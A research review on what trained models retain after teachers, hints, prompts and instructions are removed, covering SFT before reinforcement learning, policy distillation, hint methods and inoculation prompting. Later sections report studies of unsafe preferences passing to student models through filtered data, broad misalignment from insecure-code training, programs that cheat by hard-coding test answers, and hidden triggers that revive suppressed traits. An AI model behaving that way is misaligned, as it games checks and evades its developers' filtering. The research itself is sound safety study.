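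No human guided these agents, so the study doesn't measure the lasting effects of advice. But advice usually comes early, when there is little else to learn from, so such a network would overlearn it too. A reset would then remove the resulting habit from the network but leave the advised steps in memory.

Researchers now treat primacy bias as one aspect of a broader loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms, which don't always occur together: units that stop responding to any input, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar. Remedies include resets, continual replacement of parts of the network, and changes to its architecture. *AltNet* (2025) points out that nobody has identified the underlying cause and that full resets make performance drop sharply, which would be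 a serious problem for a robot already in use.

Training settings matter for language models too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights during pretraining, makes a model easier to adapt afterwards. Some models that performed worse after pretraining performed better after further training. A model's score at the end of one stage is therefore a poor guide to how much the next stage can change it.

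### Imitation before reinforcement learning

The example solutions in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are also a form of guidance. They raise a language model's success rate, which gives later reinforcement learning something to reward, but they can make its responses too uniform. Standard SFT raises the probability of the one next word that appears in the example. According to *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), this can make other plausible words vanish, including ones the pretrained model favoured. The paper's alternative adds a term that preserves the model's relative preferences among those other words.

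SFT can make a model less likely to try a useful approach later in training. If SFT lowers the approach's probability from 1% to 0.001%, a model that draws eight responses per prompt goes from trying it about once in 13 prompts to about once in 12,500. Training with the exact gradient would eventually find the approach because it is still possible, but a run of a few hundred steps may never find it.

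Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, measured the effect on a coding model with 3 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the same 5,000 example solutions, followed by 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO. Before reinforcement learning, more SFT raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 15.1% to 18.7%. The order reversed during reinforcement learning, when the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts peaked at 81% for the model with one pass and at 48% for the model with 5.8.

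They explain this by the way GRPO assigns credit. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and draws $g$ responses, the chance that all of them earn the same reward is

$$(1-p)^g + p^g.$$

Such a group gives the model nothing to learn from. With eight responses per group, more than half of the groups are wasted once the success rate $p$ drops below 8.3%. In one run, the success rate of the model with the most SFT fell to 2% by step 200, where 85% of its groups would be wasted. This explains why a model stays stuck at a low success rate, but something else must have caused the initial drop, because only about a fifth of the groups would have been wasted at the original 18.7%.

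Aphale and Liu tried two fixes, and both failed. A penalty for leaving the starting policy lowered the peak success rate for both the least and the most trained models. Label smoothing, a change to SFT that spreads some probability over all words, raised the success rate before reinforcement learning to 60%, but the peak success rate with ten attempts afterwards was only 21%. More randomness evidently doesn't help unless it produces useful alternatives. They tested each fix with only one random seed and at one strength.

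The size of the main effect is also uncertain. In a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem instead of 20, the model with the least SFT scored 60% after reinforcement learning and the model with the most scored 55%, a much smaller gap. A second coding model, with 6.7 billion parameters and a single-attempt success rate of at least 35% from the start, showed no reversal. This fits the explanation, since that model always had enough mixed groups to learn from.

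Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale, in hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on maths problems. Repeated passes over the same examples kept raising scores after SFT, but the models then improved less during reinforcement learning. Training only on the shortest solutions had the same drawback. For one Llama model, the score after SFT explained just 43% of the variation in the final score.

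Some of the comparisons include a nearly unguided control, a model that went straight to reinforcement learning without SFT. Some models given SFT started reinforcement learning with higher scores than this control but finished substantially worse. For a Qwen model, final performance declined as the number of SFT passes increased. A Mistral model trained on more SFT examples scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, so whether imitation does harm depends on the model and the amount of repetition.

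A better predictor was whether the model could solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts. When Kang and colleagues compared different sets of examples, this measure ranked a Llama model's eventual results with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.69 for success on a single attempt. This makes sense if reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's occasional successes more reliable. A score over many attempts partly reflects the range of a model's solutions, which can shrink even as its single-attempt score rises. But the measure is incomplete, since Aphale and Liu's models had similar scores over 64 attempts before reinforcement learning and later diverged.

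*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes such failures to lost plasticity. Its remedy, Rejuvenation, moves the model partway back towards its pretrained version and resets selected neurons. If the model's only problem is that it no longer tries good alternatives, showing it those alternatives should be enough, whereas a network that has lost plasticity would learn little from them. Nikishin and colleagues settled this question for their robot by swapping stored experience, and a similar swap between models with little and much SFT could help settle it here.

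## What does a student keep from a teacher policy after the teacher is removed?

An example solution shows a language model one next word at a time. In policy distillation, the student instead learns from the teacher's probabilities for every action. In each state $s$, training lowers the cross-entropy between the teacher's policy $\pi_T$ and the student's policy $\pi_S$:

$$H(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = -\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_S(a \mid s)$$

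This loss is lowest when the two policies are identical. If the teacher takes the left corridor 90% of the time, a student that chooses evenly has a loss of 0.69, and one that matches the teacher has a loss of 0.33. The formula doesn't include task reward, so the student copies the teacher's mistakes as closely as its good moves. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained this way can inherit persistent errors even with abundant data.

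### The teacher's trajectories or the student's own

A student can learn to match its teacher's policy either in the states the teacher visits or in the states it reaches by acting itself. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, tried both in 1,000 random grid worlds. Students that followed their own trajectories matched the teacher's performance in about a third as many training steps as those trained on the teacher's. A teacher that nearly always picks the same action in a given state visits few states, so a student trained only on those doesn't learn what the teacher would do elsewhere. The advantage of using the student's trajectories shrank as the teacher's actions became more random.

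Language models show no such clear advantage. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled larger Llama models into smaller ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student trained on its own responses and 73% when it trained on the teacher's.

With a flawed teacher, it matters more whether the student also learns from reward. Czarnecki and colleagues changed the teacher's preferred action in a quarter of the states. Students that only copied this teacher levelled off at 2 to 4 points, compared with about 7 for the intact teacher. Adding the task reward raised the score to about 6.5. The score returned to about 7 when students copied the teacher only in states where it could expect more reward than they could.

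### Kickstarting

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the teacher as a temporary aid. The student acts for itself, and at training step $k$ it minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S),$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. The weight $\lambda_k$ falls during training and should eventually reach zero.

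The tests covered 30 three-dimensional tasks, including navigation and laser tag, with scores scaled so that human performance was 100. A small teacher network scored 39.7. After 10 billion frames, a large student that started with the teacher's help scored 56.9, while a control, an identical network trained without a teacher, scored 51.9. An automatic tuning method had reduced the weight on imitating the teacher to almost nothing by 2 billion frames. The student led the control by 4.9 points at that stage and by 5.0 at the end. The benefit therefore outlasted the teacher's guidance, though the control was still improving and might have caught up with more training.

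Schmitt and colleagues also tried fixed schedules for the weight, with the same small teacher:

| Imitation weight | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 60.5 |
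| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 50.3 |

With a constant weight, the student scored barely higher than its teacher. With the strongest and slowest fade, it ended slightly below the control, even though it had trained for 6 billion frames without a teacher. The 1.6-point gap could be due to chance, because each score averages only three agents. But students with slow fades ended with clearly lower scores than those with quick fades.

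A student with several expert teachers scored 73.8. One of its tasks was to hunt a single opponent through a maze, where rewards were so rare that neither the unguided agent nor the expert assigned to that task learned anything. The student mastered the task by drawing on another expert, which had trained with three opponents, and it kept the skill after the teacher was gone.

### What the imitation term does while it is on

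A single choice between two actions shows how the teacher changes the student's objective. Suppose the student maximises its reward minus $\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$, the penalty common in language-model training, with the teacher as the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, a small shift of probability between actions can't raise the objective, so $r(a) - \lambda \log[\pi(a)/\pi_T(a)]$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

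$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_T(a)\, e^{r(a)/\lambda}.$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds that this optimum is unique.

Suppose the teacher takes the worse action, with reward 0, 90% of the time, and the better one, with reward 1, 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the two actions have weights of 0.9 and $0.1e \approx 0.27$, so the best policy still takes the worse action 77% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the better action's weight is $0.1e^{10} \approx 2{,}203$, and the worse action's share drops to about 0.04%. If the two rewards are equal, the exponential factor cancels, and the student keeps the teacher's 90% and 10% split for every positive $\lambda$.

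Kickstarting measures divergence in the opposite direction, from teacher to student. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for that case:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\pi_T(a)}{c - r(a)}$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the same example, the worse action keeps a 68% share at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it keeps 8.9%, over 200 times its share under the other penalty. The cross-entropy grows without limit as the student's probability of taking an action the teacher uses approaches zero, so even a weak teacher term preserves some of the teacher's bad habits. With equal rewards, this version also leaves the student at 90% and 10%.

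More training doesn't help while the distillation term is on, because it only brings the student closer to the biased optimum. *I-SDPO* (2026) predicts this limit for language models whenever the mismatch with the teacher and the weight on distillation both persist. In richer tasks, there may be no optimum to approach. Czarnecki and colleagues constructed a case in which the teacher can distinguish two states that the student can't, and a student that combined imitation with reward oscillated forever. They also found a correction to the reward that restores convergence.

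In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler (2024) measured the effect of a fixed imitation weight when teachers were damaged. Adding random noise to the teachers' parameters cut their scores on four Atari games to 34% of the original. Students that only imitated these teachers reached 40% to 46%, and students that also learned from reward reached 64%. On four other games, the damaged teachers scored 65% and the students that used both imitation and reward scored 71%. With undamaged teachers, lower imitation weights produced better students in the Atari games. The teachers were never removed, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the remaining loss the students would have recovered without them.

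### When the weight reaches zero

Once $\lambda$ is zero, the best policy is again the one that earns the most task reward. The teacher no longer affects the student's objective, but it has set the probabilities from which the student continues training.

If the actions earn different rewards, the bias from that starting point can fade quickly. A student that starts out choosing the worse action 90% of the time and follows the exact softmax gradient with a step size of 1 prefers the better action after eight steps. If the rewards were nearly equal, the bias would still be temporary but would last much longer.

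With equal rewards, the gradient is zero, so the student stays at 90% and 10% permanently, while a control that started even stays even. If the agent also has worse actions to unlearn, the teacher's favourite extends its lead, as with the tied actions described earlier. Fading $\lambda$ out slowly doesn't remove the bias. For every positive $\lambda$, the best policy keeps the teacher's ratio between equally good actions. When $\lambda$ reaches zero, every ratio earns the same reward, so nothing pushes the student away from the one it has.

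An entropy bonus would push a student away from its teacher's arbitrary preferences. Schmitt and colleagues trained their agents with one, so their students may have lost some of those preferences, but the researchers compared only scores and did not measure how closely the students still resembled their teachers.

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If it follows distillation, that starting policy is the distilled student, so the preferences the student copied remain part of the objective after the teacher is removed.

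Piskorz and colleagues found that, after distillation, students that had learned from their own responses did better on harder arithmetic puzzles than students that had learned from the teacher's. When they trained the students further using reinforcement learning with checkable answers, that advantage did not reliably persist. They compared two ways of using a teacher, rather than training with and without one, but the result fits the pattern of effects fading where the reward distinguishes good answers from bad.

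### Advice that becomes part of the policy

In Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, the teacher is a policy that follows human advice. This policy first learns to act on inputs such as "go left" or a point to head for, and earns reward for following them. A coach then guides it through a new task. Finally, a second policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions without seeing the advice. The second policy has no input for advice, so it can't depend on the coach's presence, and anything it gained from the coaching is in its own parameters. (Developers use a similar procedure to train prompts and hints into language models.)

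Watkins and colleagues counted every piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one unit of supervision. In simple mazes, training with the best form of advice took an eighth as many units as training with demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning, even counting the units spent on learning to follow advice. A simulated four-legged robot coached by a human for 30 minutes performed about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning with 3,000 more units, though this comparison had only two runs per condition.

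In larger mazes for the same robot, reinforcement learning failed throughout the main experiment but reached near-perfect performance after a million units. The distilled policy learned sooner and then levelled off. It trains purely by imitation, so when the first policy misinterprets advice, the distilled policy copies the resulting actions and no reward corrects them. Watkins and colleagues did not then train the distilled policy on the task reward, which would have shown whether the errors last.

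### Human games and AlphaGo Zero

Human experts can also serve as the teacher. According to DeepMind (2017), early versions of its Go program AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games, while AlphaGo Zero began with random play and learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves. The human-trained network played better at first and predicted professional moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of training.

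This shows the limits of imitation alone, because the human-trained network never went on to reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master is a better test of a lasting bias. It started from human games and then trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero. The final version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. If the human start caused that defeat, its effect survived extensive training on the correct reward. But Master also used handcrafted features, and fast simulated games during its search, so we can't tell from the match how much the human data contributed.

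AlphaGo Zero's development also suggests that human-like habits need not be permanent. It independently discovered corner sequences that professionals use, and after 47 hours it most often played one that is common in human games. It later discovered a new variation and preferred it. An agent that learned the same sequence from human games might also abandon it if it kept exploring.

### Traits unrelated to the task

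Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on 10,000 of these lists often became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

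The effect was fragile. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added weights (LoRA), and it depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its responses when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. In a related experiment, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) eliminated nearly all of the inherited trait by removing one learned direction from the model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to bring them up.

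Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a broader effect in ordinary distillation. They trained one copy of a Qwen model to avoid harm, and another to accept it, when an operational goal conflicts with human safety. Both copies then answered the same science questions. Students from other base models learned from only the correct answers and then faced decisions involving a risk of harm. A Granite student avoided the harmful option 52% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a smaller Qwen student, the figures were 59% and 31%.

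Both teachers had answered the science questions correctly, so the questions gave no reason to prefer either one. In the two-action example, an arbitrary preference stays in the state where the student copied it. In a network with shared weights, however, copying a teacher's wording in science answers can shift decisions about safety. Much of the signal was in the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap between students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random positions had little effect on Qwen and slightly widened the gap for Granite.

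Inspecting the training text is therefore a weak safeguard. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student agents inherited a teacher's unsafe preference from records of safe tasks, even after strict keyword filtering. Transfer can also occur when the teacher writes none of the text. When Tang and Yen had student models write their own answers and teachers only score them, the gap shrank to 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite but remained significant. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that misalignment can transfer through scoring alone.

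The transfer was weaker with teachers from the Mistral family, and the Granite students hardly differed. The students also didn't change consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

Tang and Yen also trained the students further after distillation. Preference optimisation made them more likely to avoid harm, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than a student of the unmodified teacher, even though both students received the same training. This training rewarded safer choices in general and ran for a limited time, so the inherited difference could still be transient.

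## What remains in a language model when training hints and instructions are removed?

A developer can delete guidance from a language model's prompt, but the model may keep what it learned while the guidance was there. Developers often want this, since a hint on a hard problem is only worth giving if the model can later solve such problems without it. In other cases, they add an instruction during training so that the behaviour it describes will disappear when they delete the instruction.

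### Hints for problems a model never solves

In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, so it can stay stuck on problems it almost never solves. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, less than 1% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. With a hint that raises its success rate to one half, 99% of groups contain both.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, have the model write its own hints by condensing a reference solution into a short plan, which follows the problem in the prompt. The reward doesn't change, and the tests after training use no hints. Their method, SAGE, starts each problem at level 0 (no hint) and moves up a level whenever a whole group of responses fails, until the model gives a correct response or reaches level 3 (the most informative hint). Hints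 are therefore withdrawn automatically as the model learns to solve problems without them. A small Llama model used fewer and fewer hints as it improved.

A faster version draws only one group per problem. It raises a problem's hint level by one if the success rate in the previous pass was below 35%, and never lowers it. It took about half as long to train and scored 0.4 to 1.1 points lower.

The control was the same model trained with GRPO and no hints. In training, the Llama control never produced a correct answer to 40% of the problems, compared with 30% for the model trained with hints.

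SAGE leaves the hint in the input when it computes each update, so it directly trains only the model's behaviour with the hint, although the aim is to improve the model without hints. When Liao and colleagues tried deleting the hint before the update on a set of very hard problems, the average score fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. They attribute the drop to the update treating responses generated with the hint as if they had been generated without it.

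### Measuring reliance on a hint

A hint can produce correct answers without teaching anything that lasts. If a model fails to factor $x^2-5x+6$, a suggestion to try factoring leaves it some work to do, while a hint containing $(x-2)(x-3)$ does the step for it. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference by asking how much more likely the hint $h$ makes a response $\tau$ to question $q$:

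$$\rho = \log \pi(\tau \mid q+h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

They call this hint reliance. It is zero if the model would have been just as likely to write the response without the hint.

Let $p_h$ be the success rate with the hint and $p$ the rate without it. The probability of any particular correct response is the success rate times that response's share of the correct responses. When we average $\rho$ over the correct hinted responses, the success rates contribute $\log(p_h/p)$. The shares contribute a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Average reliance $\rho_c$ is therefore at least $\log(p_h/p)$, which rearranges to

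$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}.$$

If a model solves the hinted problem half the time with an average reliance of 2, it must already solve the unhinted problem at least 6.8% of the time. With an average reliance of 7, that minimum is only 0.05%.

This inequality describes the model before it learns from the hinted answers, so it doesn't prove that training on low-reliance answers will help more, although that is a reasonable guess. It does show that reliance can't be low when a hint lets the model often solve a problem it would otherwise almost never solve. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% requires a reliance of at least $\log 500 \approx 6.2$.

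Xia and colleagues train a second language model to write the hints. It sees the problem, one of the first model's failed attempts and the reference solution, and it proposes four hints. Each valid hint earns

$$\left[1-(1-p_h)^G-p_h^G\right] \times e^{-\max(\hat\rho,\,0)/T},$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in a group, $\hat\rho$ is the average reliance per word piece and $T$ is 0.3. The first factor is the probability of a mixed group, and the second penalizes reliance. A hint that gives away the answer earns −0.2. Dividing by the length of the response stops long answers from looking more reliant, but the inequality doesn't hold for this version, so the case for the penalty depends on the results.

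The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems, without hints.

| Training | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Self-written hints (SAGE) | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| Trained hint writer, no reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| Trained hint writer with reliance penalty | 24.6 | 44.2 |

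Reliance climbed steadily during training without the penalty and stayed low with it. The final scores differ in the expected direction, but by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. Both research groups also tested the models every 50 steps on these same problems and reported the best result, which inflates every method's score. With the trained hint writer, a training step takes 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as with ordinary GRPO.

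The penalty also made the hints shorter. For a geometry problem about a moving line segment, the hint writer trained with the penalty wrote a hint to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, while the one trained without it wrote 108 words setting up the equations. But low reliance doesn't guarantee that a hint is conceptual. Another hint from the penalized writer, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, included a result "just above 25", when the correct answer is exactly 25.

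### Replies to a deleted hint

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, train agents on long programming tasks using a system that saves the agent's files and conversation after every turn. When the first attempts at a task fail, the same model reviews them together with the test results, picks a point to resume from, and works out what to do differently.

The simplest way to give the agent this advice is to put it in a message in the conversation. In response, the agent tended to recite the message, quote the names of tests it had never seen, or refer to the message to justify later steps. The developer has to delete the message before training, because the agent won't receive one in ordinary use. But the agent's replies stay in the training data "without a visible cause", so the model learns to cite information that isn't there.

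SPROUT instead writes the advice as the agent's own next turn, with brief reasoning followed by real commands. A judge model filters out turns that mention hidden tests or other attempts, and the rest stay in the training data as ordinary actions. On three programming benchmarks, SPROUT raised the scores of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters from 62.7% to 84.3%, from 37.2% to 40.7%, and from 49.4% to 64.0%. Ordinary GRPO reached 74.5%, 33.6% and 39.3%, so the last two scores were lower than before training. SPROUT also changes where attempts start and how the reward is assigned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting the advice.

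Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting the advice removes the odd replies but not the influence of the test results. The agent still learns to make a move that someone with more information chose. It can learn to use clues that favour the move if the conversation up to that point contains any, but otherwise it is learning to guess.

### Distilling a prompt into a model

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. The teacher sees the question $x$ and the prompt $c$, while the student, often a copy of the same model, sees only the question. In the version that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, studied, the student writes a response and training reduces

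$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

If this works perfectly, giving the prompt back to the student should make no difference. Wang and colleagues tested this in 14 configurations: four models on two question-answering tasks, two teacher–student pairs on two text games, and two models on maths. In eight of the 14, the student did worse when it was given the prompt again.

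In one example, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 60.0% of a set of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 73.2% with it before distillation. After distillation, it scored 74.8% without the prompt but only 65.3% with it. With the prompt, it got wrong 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without it, a percentage Wang and colleagues call the harm rate. They attribute the problem to the training objective, which constrains the student model's behavior only when the prompt is absent.

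The harm rate is easiest to interpret for the question-answering tasks, where the models always gave their most probable answer. In the games and maths problems, they sampled their responses at random, so some answers would have changed from right to wrong even if the prompt had no effect. This probably explains much of the 15.9% harm rate for a small Qwen model on maths, since its accuracy was almost the same with the prompt (61.6%) as without it (61.7%).

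As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a second term to the training objective:

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi_S(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The bar means that the update treats the student's behaviour without the prompt as a fixed target and moves its behaviour with the prompt towards it. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5 in most configurations. Training this way reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, with an average reduction of 7.2 points across all 14. For the Llama model on medical questions, the harm rate fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%.

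The remedy can hurt performance if the student hasn't absorbed everything useful in the prompt. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, a small student won 73.4% of games without its prompt and 86.5% with it. Adding the extra term reduced the win rate with the prompt to 70.1%, because it trained the student to behave as if the prompt weren't there. All of these results come from one training run per configuration.

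The usual way to test whether a model has absorbed guidance is to remove the guidance and see whether the behaviour continues. The Llama student passes this test. Restoring the guidance is also a useful check, because a model can lose the ability to use a prompt while learning to do without it.

### Deleting the instructions but keeping the actions

*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to records of real agents at work. Many agents can load a "skill", a package of instructions for a job such as debugging. Agents loaded a skill and then acted on it in only 3.2% of some 3.4 million records. The researchers selected records where a generally useful skill had helped, deleted the skill's text and every reference to loading it, and trained models on the actions that remained. A language model checked each edited record for leftover references and broken logic, which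 should limit the problem of unexplained replies.

The experiment compared three kinds of training data on two models, with 8 and 72 billion parameters. The first column of results shows how often the model tried to load a skill on tasks where a general skill had originally helped. The second shows how often it did so when it needed private or task-specific information. The last column shows the change in quality, rated from 1 to 5, on the first set of tasks.

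| Training data | Calls on general tasks (8B / 72B) | Calls on task-specific tasks (8B / 72B) | Change in quality (8B / 72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% / 33.6% | 50.0% / 65.4% | – |
| Skill text kept | 44.5% / 59.5% | not reported | +0.42 / −0.37 |
| General skill text deleted | 2.6% / 0.9% | 13.2% / 7.0% | +1.23 / +0.45 |
| Deleted, plus examples with skills intact | 19.5% / 30.2% | 52.6% / 65.8% | +1.00 / +0.22 |

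Models trained with the text in place learned to look for it, while those trained only on edited records stopped looking, even for information they couldn't have learned. Adding examples with skills intact restored the necessary calls, but also most of the unnecessary ones. The models apparently learned a general tendency to load skills more than they learned to tell necessary calls from unnecessary ones.

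The quality scores probably overstate how much the models absorbed from particular skills. Each model had at most three turns, so one that spent a turn trying to load a skill had fewer left for the task. The smaller model also beat its original version about as often on tasks whose skills never appeared in its training data (82%) as on the whole set (83%), so it may have learned good general working habits.

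### Instructions that inoculate

Training examples often show something undesirable along with something useful. Two research groups independently found that a developer can reduce the undesirable part by asking for it in the prompt during training and removing the request afterwards. They call this inoculation prompting.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction to capitalize had the opposite result.

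They also tested a more serious side effect. Models that learn to write insecure code can become more broadly misaligned, for example by expressing hostility to people. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated this, while the model still learned to write insecure code. The same sentence worked with two other sets of examples, including one that only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

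Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. This could work because, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the push on the logit of the example's next word is proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 2% without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction then reduces the push from 0.98 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its original strength.

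To test the idea, they taught a small Qwen model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it on capitalized Spanish. Telling the model during this training that it was Bob inoculated it against Spanish about as well as directly instructing it to speak Spanish, though "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. The prompt's meaning clearly matters, because a prompt about writing code that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors had no protective effect.

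Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, measured whether models still learned the intended skill. They trained a Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. The method also reduced flattery, toxicity and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, usually with little loss of the intended skill.

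If the proposed mechanism is right, instructions that bring out a trait more strongly before training should protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet they still protected it. Perhaps they made cheating more likely but still too rare to observe. Even so, an instruction can protect a model that doesn't visibly obey it before training.

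### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation doesn't erase the trait. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with prompts that described the model as one that writes a certain kind of code, though these prompts weren't in the training data and didn't request misbehaviour. The models also gave misaligned answers on rare occasions without any such prompt. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened how well it learned to write in capital letters, for reasons the researchers don't know.

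In preliminary tests by Wichers and colleagues, protection weakened with longer training in some settings. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. Both studies used only supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a later result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that inoculation during production reinforcement learning reduced the broad misalignment caused by cheating by 75% to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the instruction carries an extra risk because the model generates its own training data and may cheat more often when told to.

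Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They first train one adapter only on the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the mixed examples. After training, they discard the first and keep the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, the mixed examples push the second less strongly toward learning it.

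This works even for traits that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training examples were French text in a cipher the model couldn't write on request. With an adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although it saw no ordinary French in training. With an inoculation prompt, it learned the cipher too.

After inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait could return in response to prompts that shared keywords with the original instruction, imitated its structure or even negated it. The basic adapter left fewer and much weaker hidden triggers of this kind, but it also preserved less of the desired trait than prompting did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training preserved more of the desired trait but left more triggers. On average over nine tests, the three adapter methods offered the best trade-offs, but the uncertainty is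 too large to say by how much.

### Why some guidance stays tied to its cue

Learning to Hint and inoculation prompting both leave a cue in the input during training, and both depend on nearly the same quantity, which is how much more likely the cue makes a response. Xia and colleagues want correct answers that are almost as likely without the hint, so that what the model learns carries over when the hint is removed. Inoculation works best when the instruction makes the unwanted response much more likely, because the model then has little left to learn. This suggests that the more the cue accounts for a response, the less of that response the model keeps when the cue is gone. The rule is only approximate, since hints still helped when nothing kept reliance on them low, and inoculation still worked on a model that didn't visibly follow the instruction.

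Deleting the cue from the training input trains the model to produce the response without it. Whether this is useful depends on what the cue contained. A fixed prompt about how to answer medical questions applies to every such question, so a model can learn to follow it without seeing it. A hint taken from the solution to one problem contains information that the problem alone may not reveal. This may partly explain why deleting hints before the update lowered scores in Liao and colleagues' test, while context distillation often succeeded. *SkillCore* applies this distinction to its data by deleting general procedures and keeping task-specific ones.

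Most of this evidence concerns skill. The hint studies count correct answers and working programs. A model that solves more problems after hinted training has become better at earning the task reward, but there is no sign that it pursues anything else. The studies also don't continue training the hinted models and their controls without hints, so the controls might catch up with more training.

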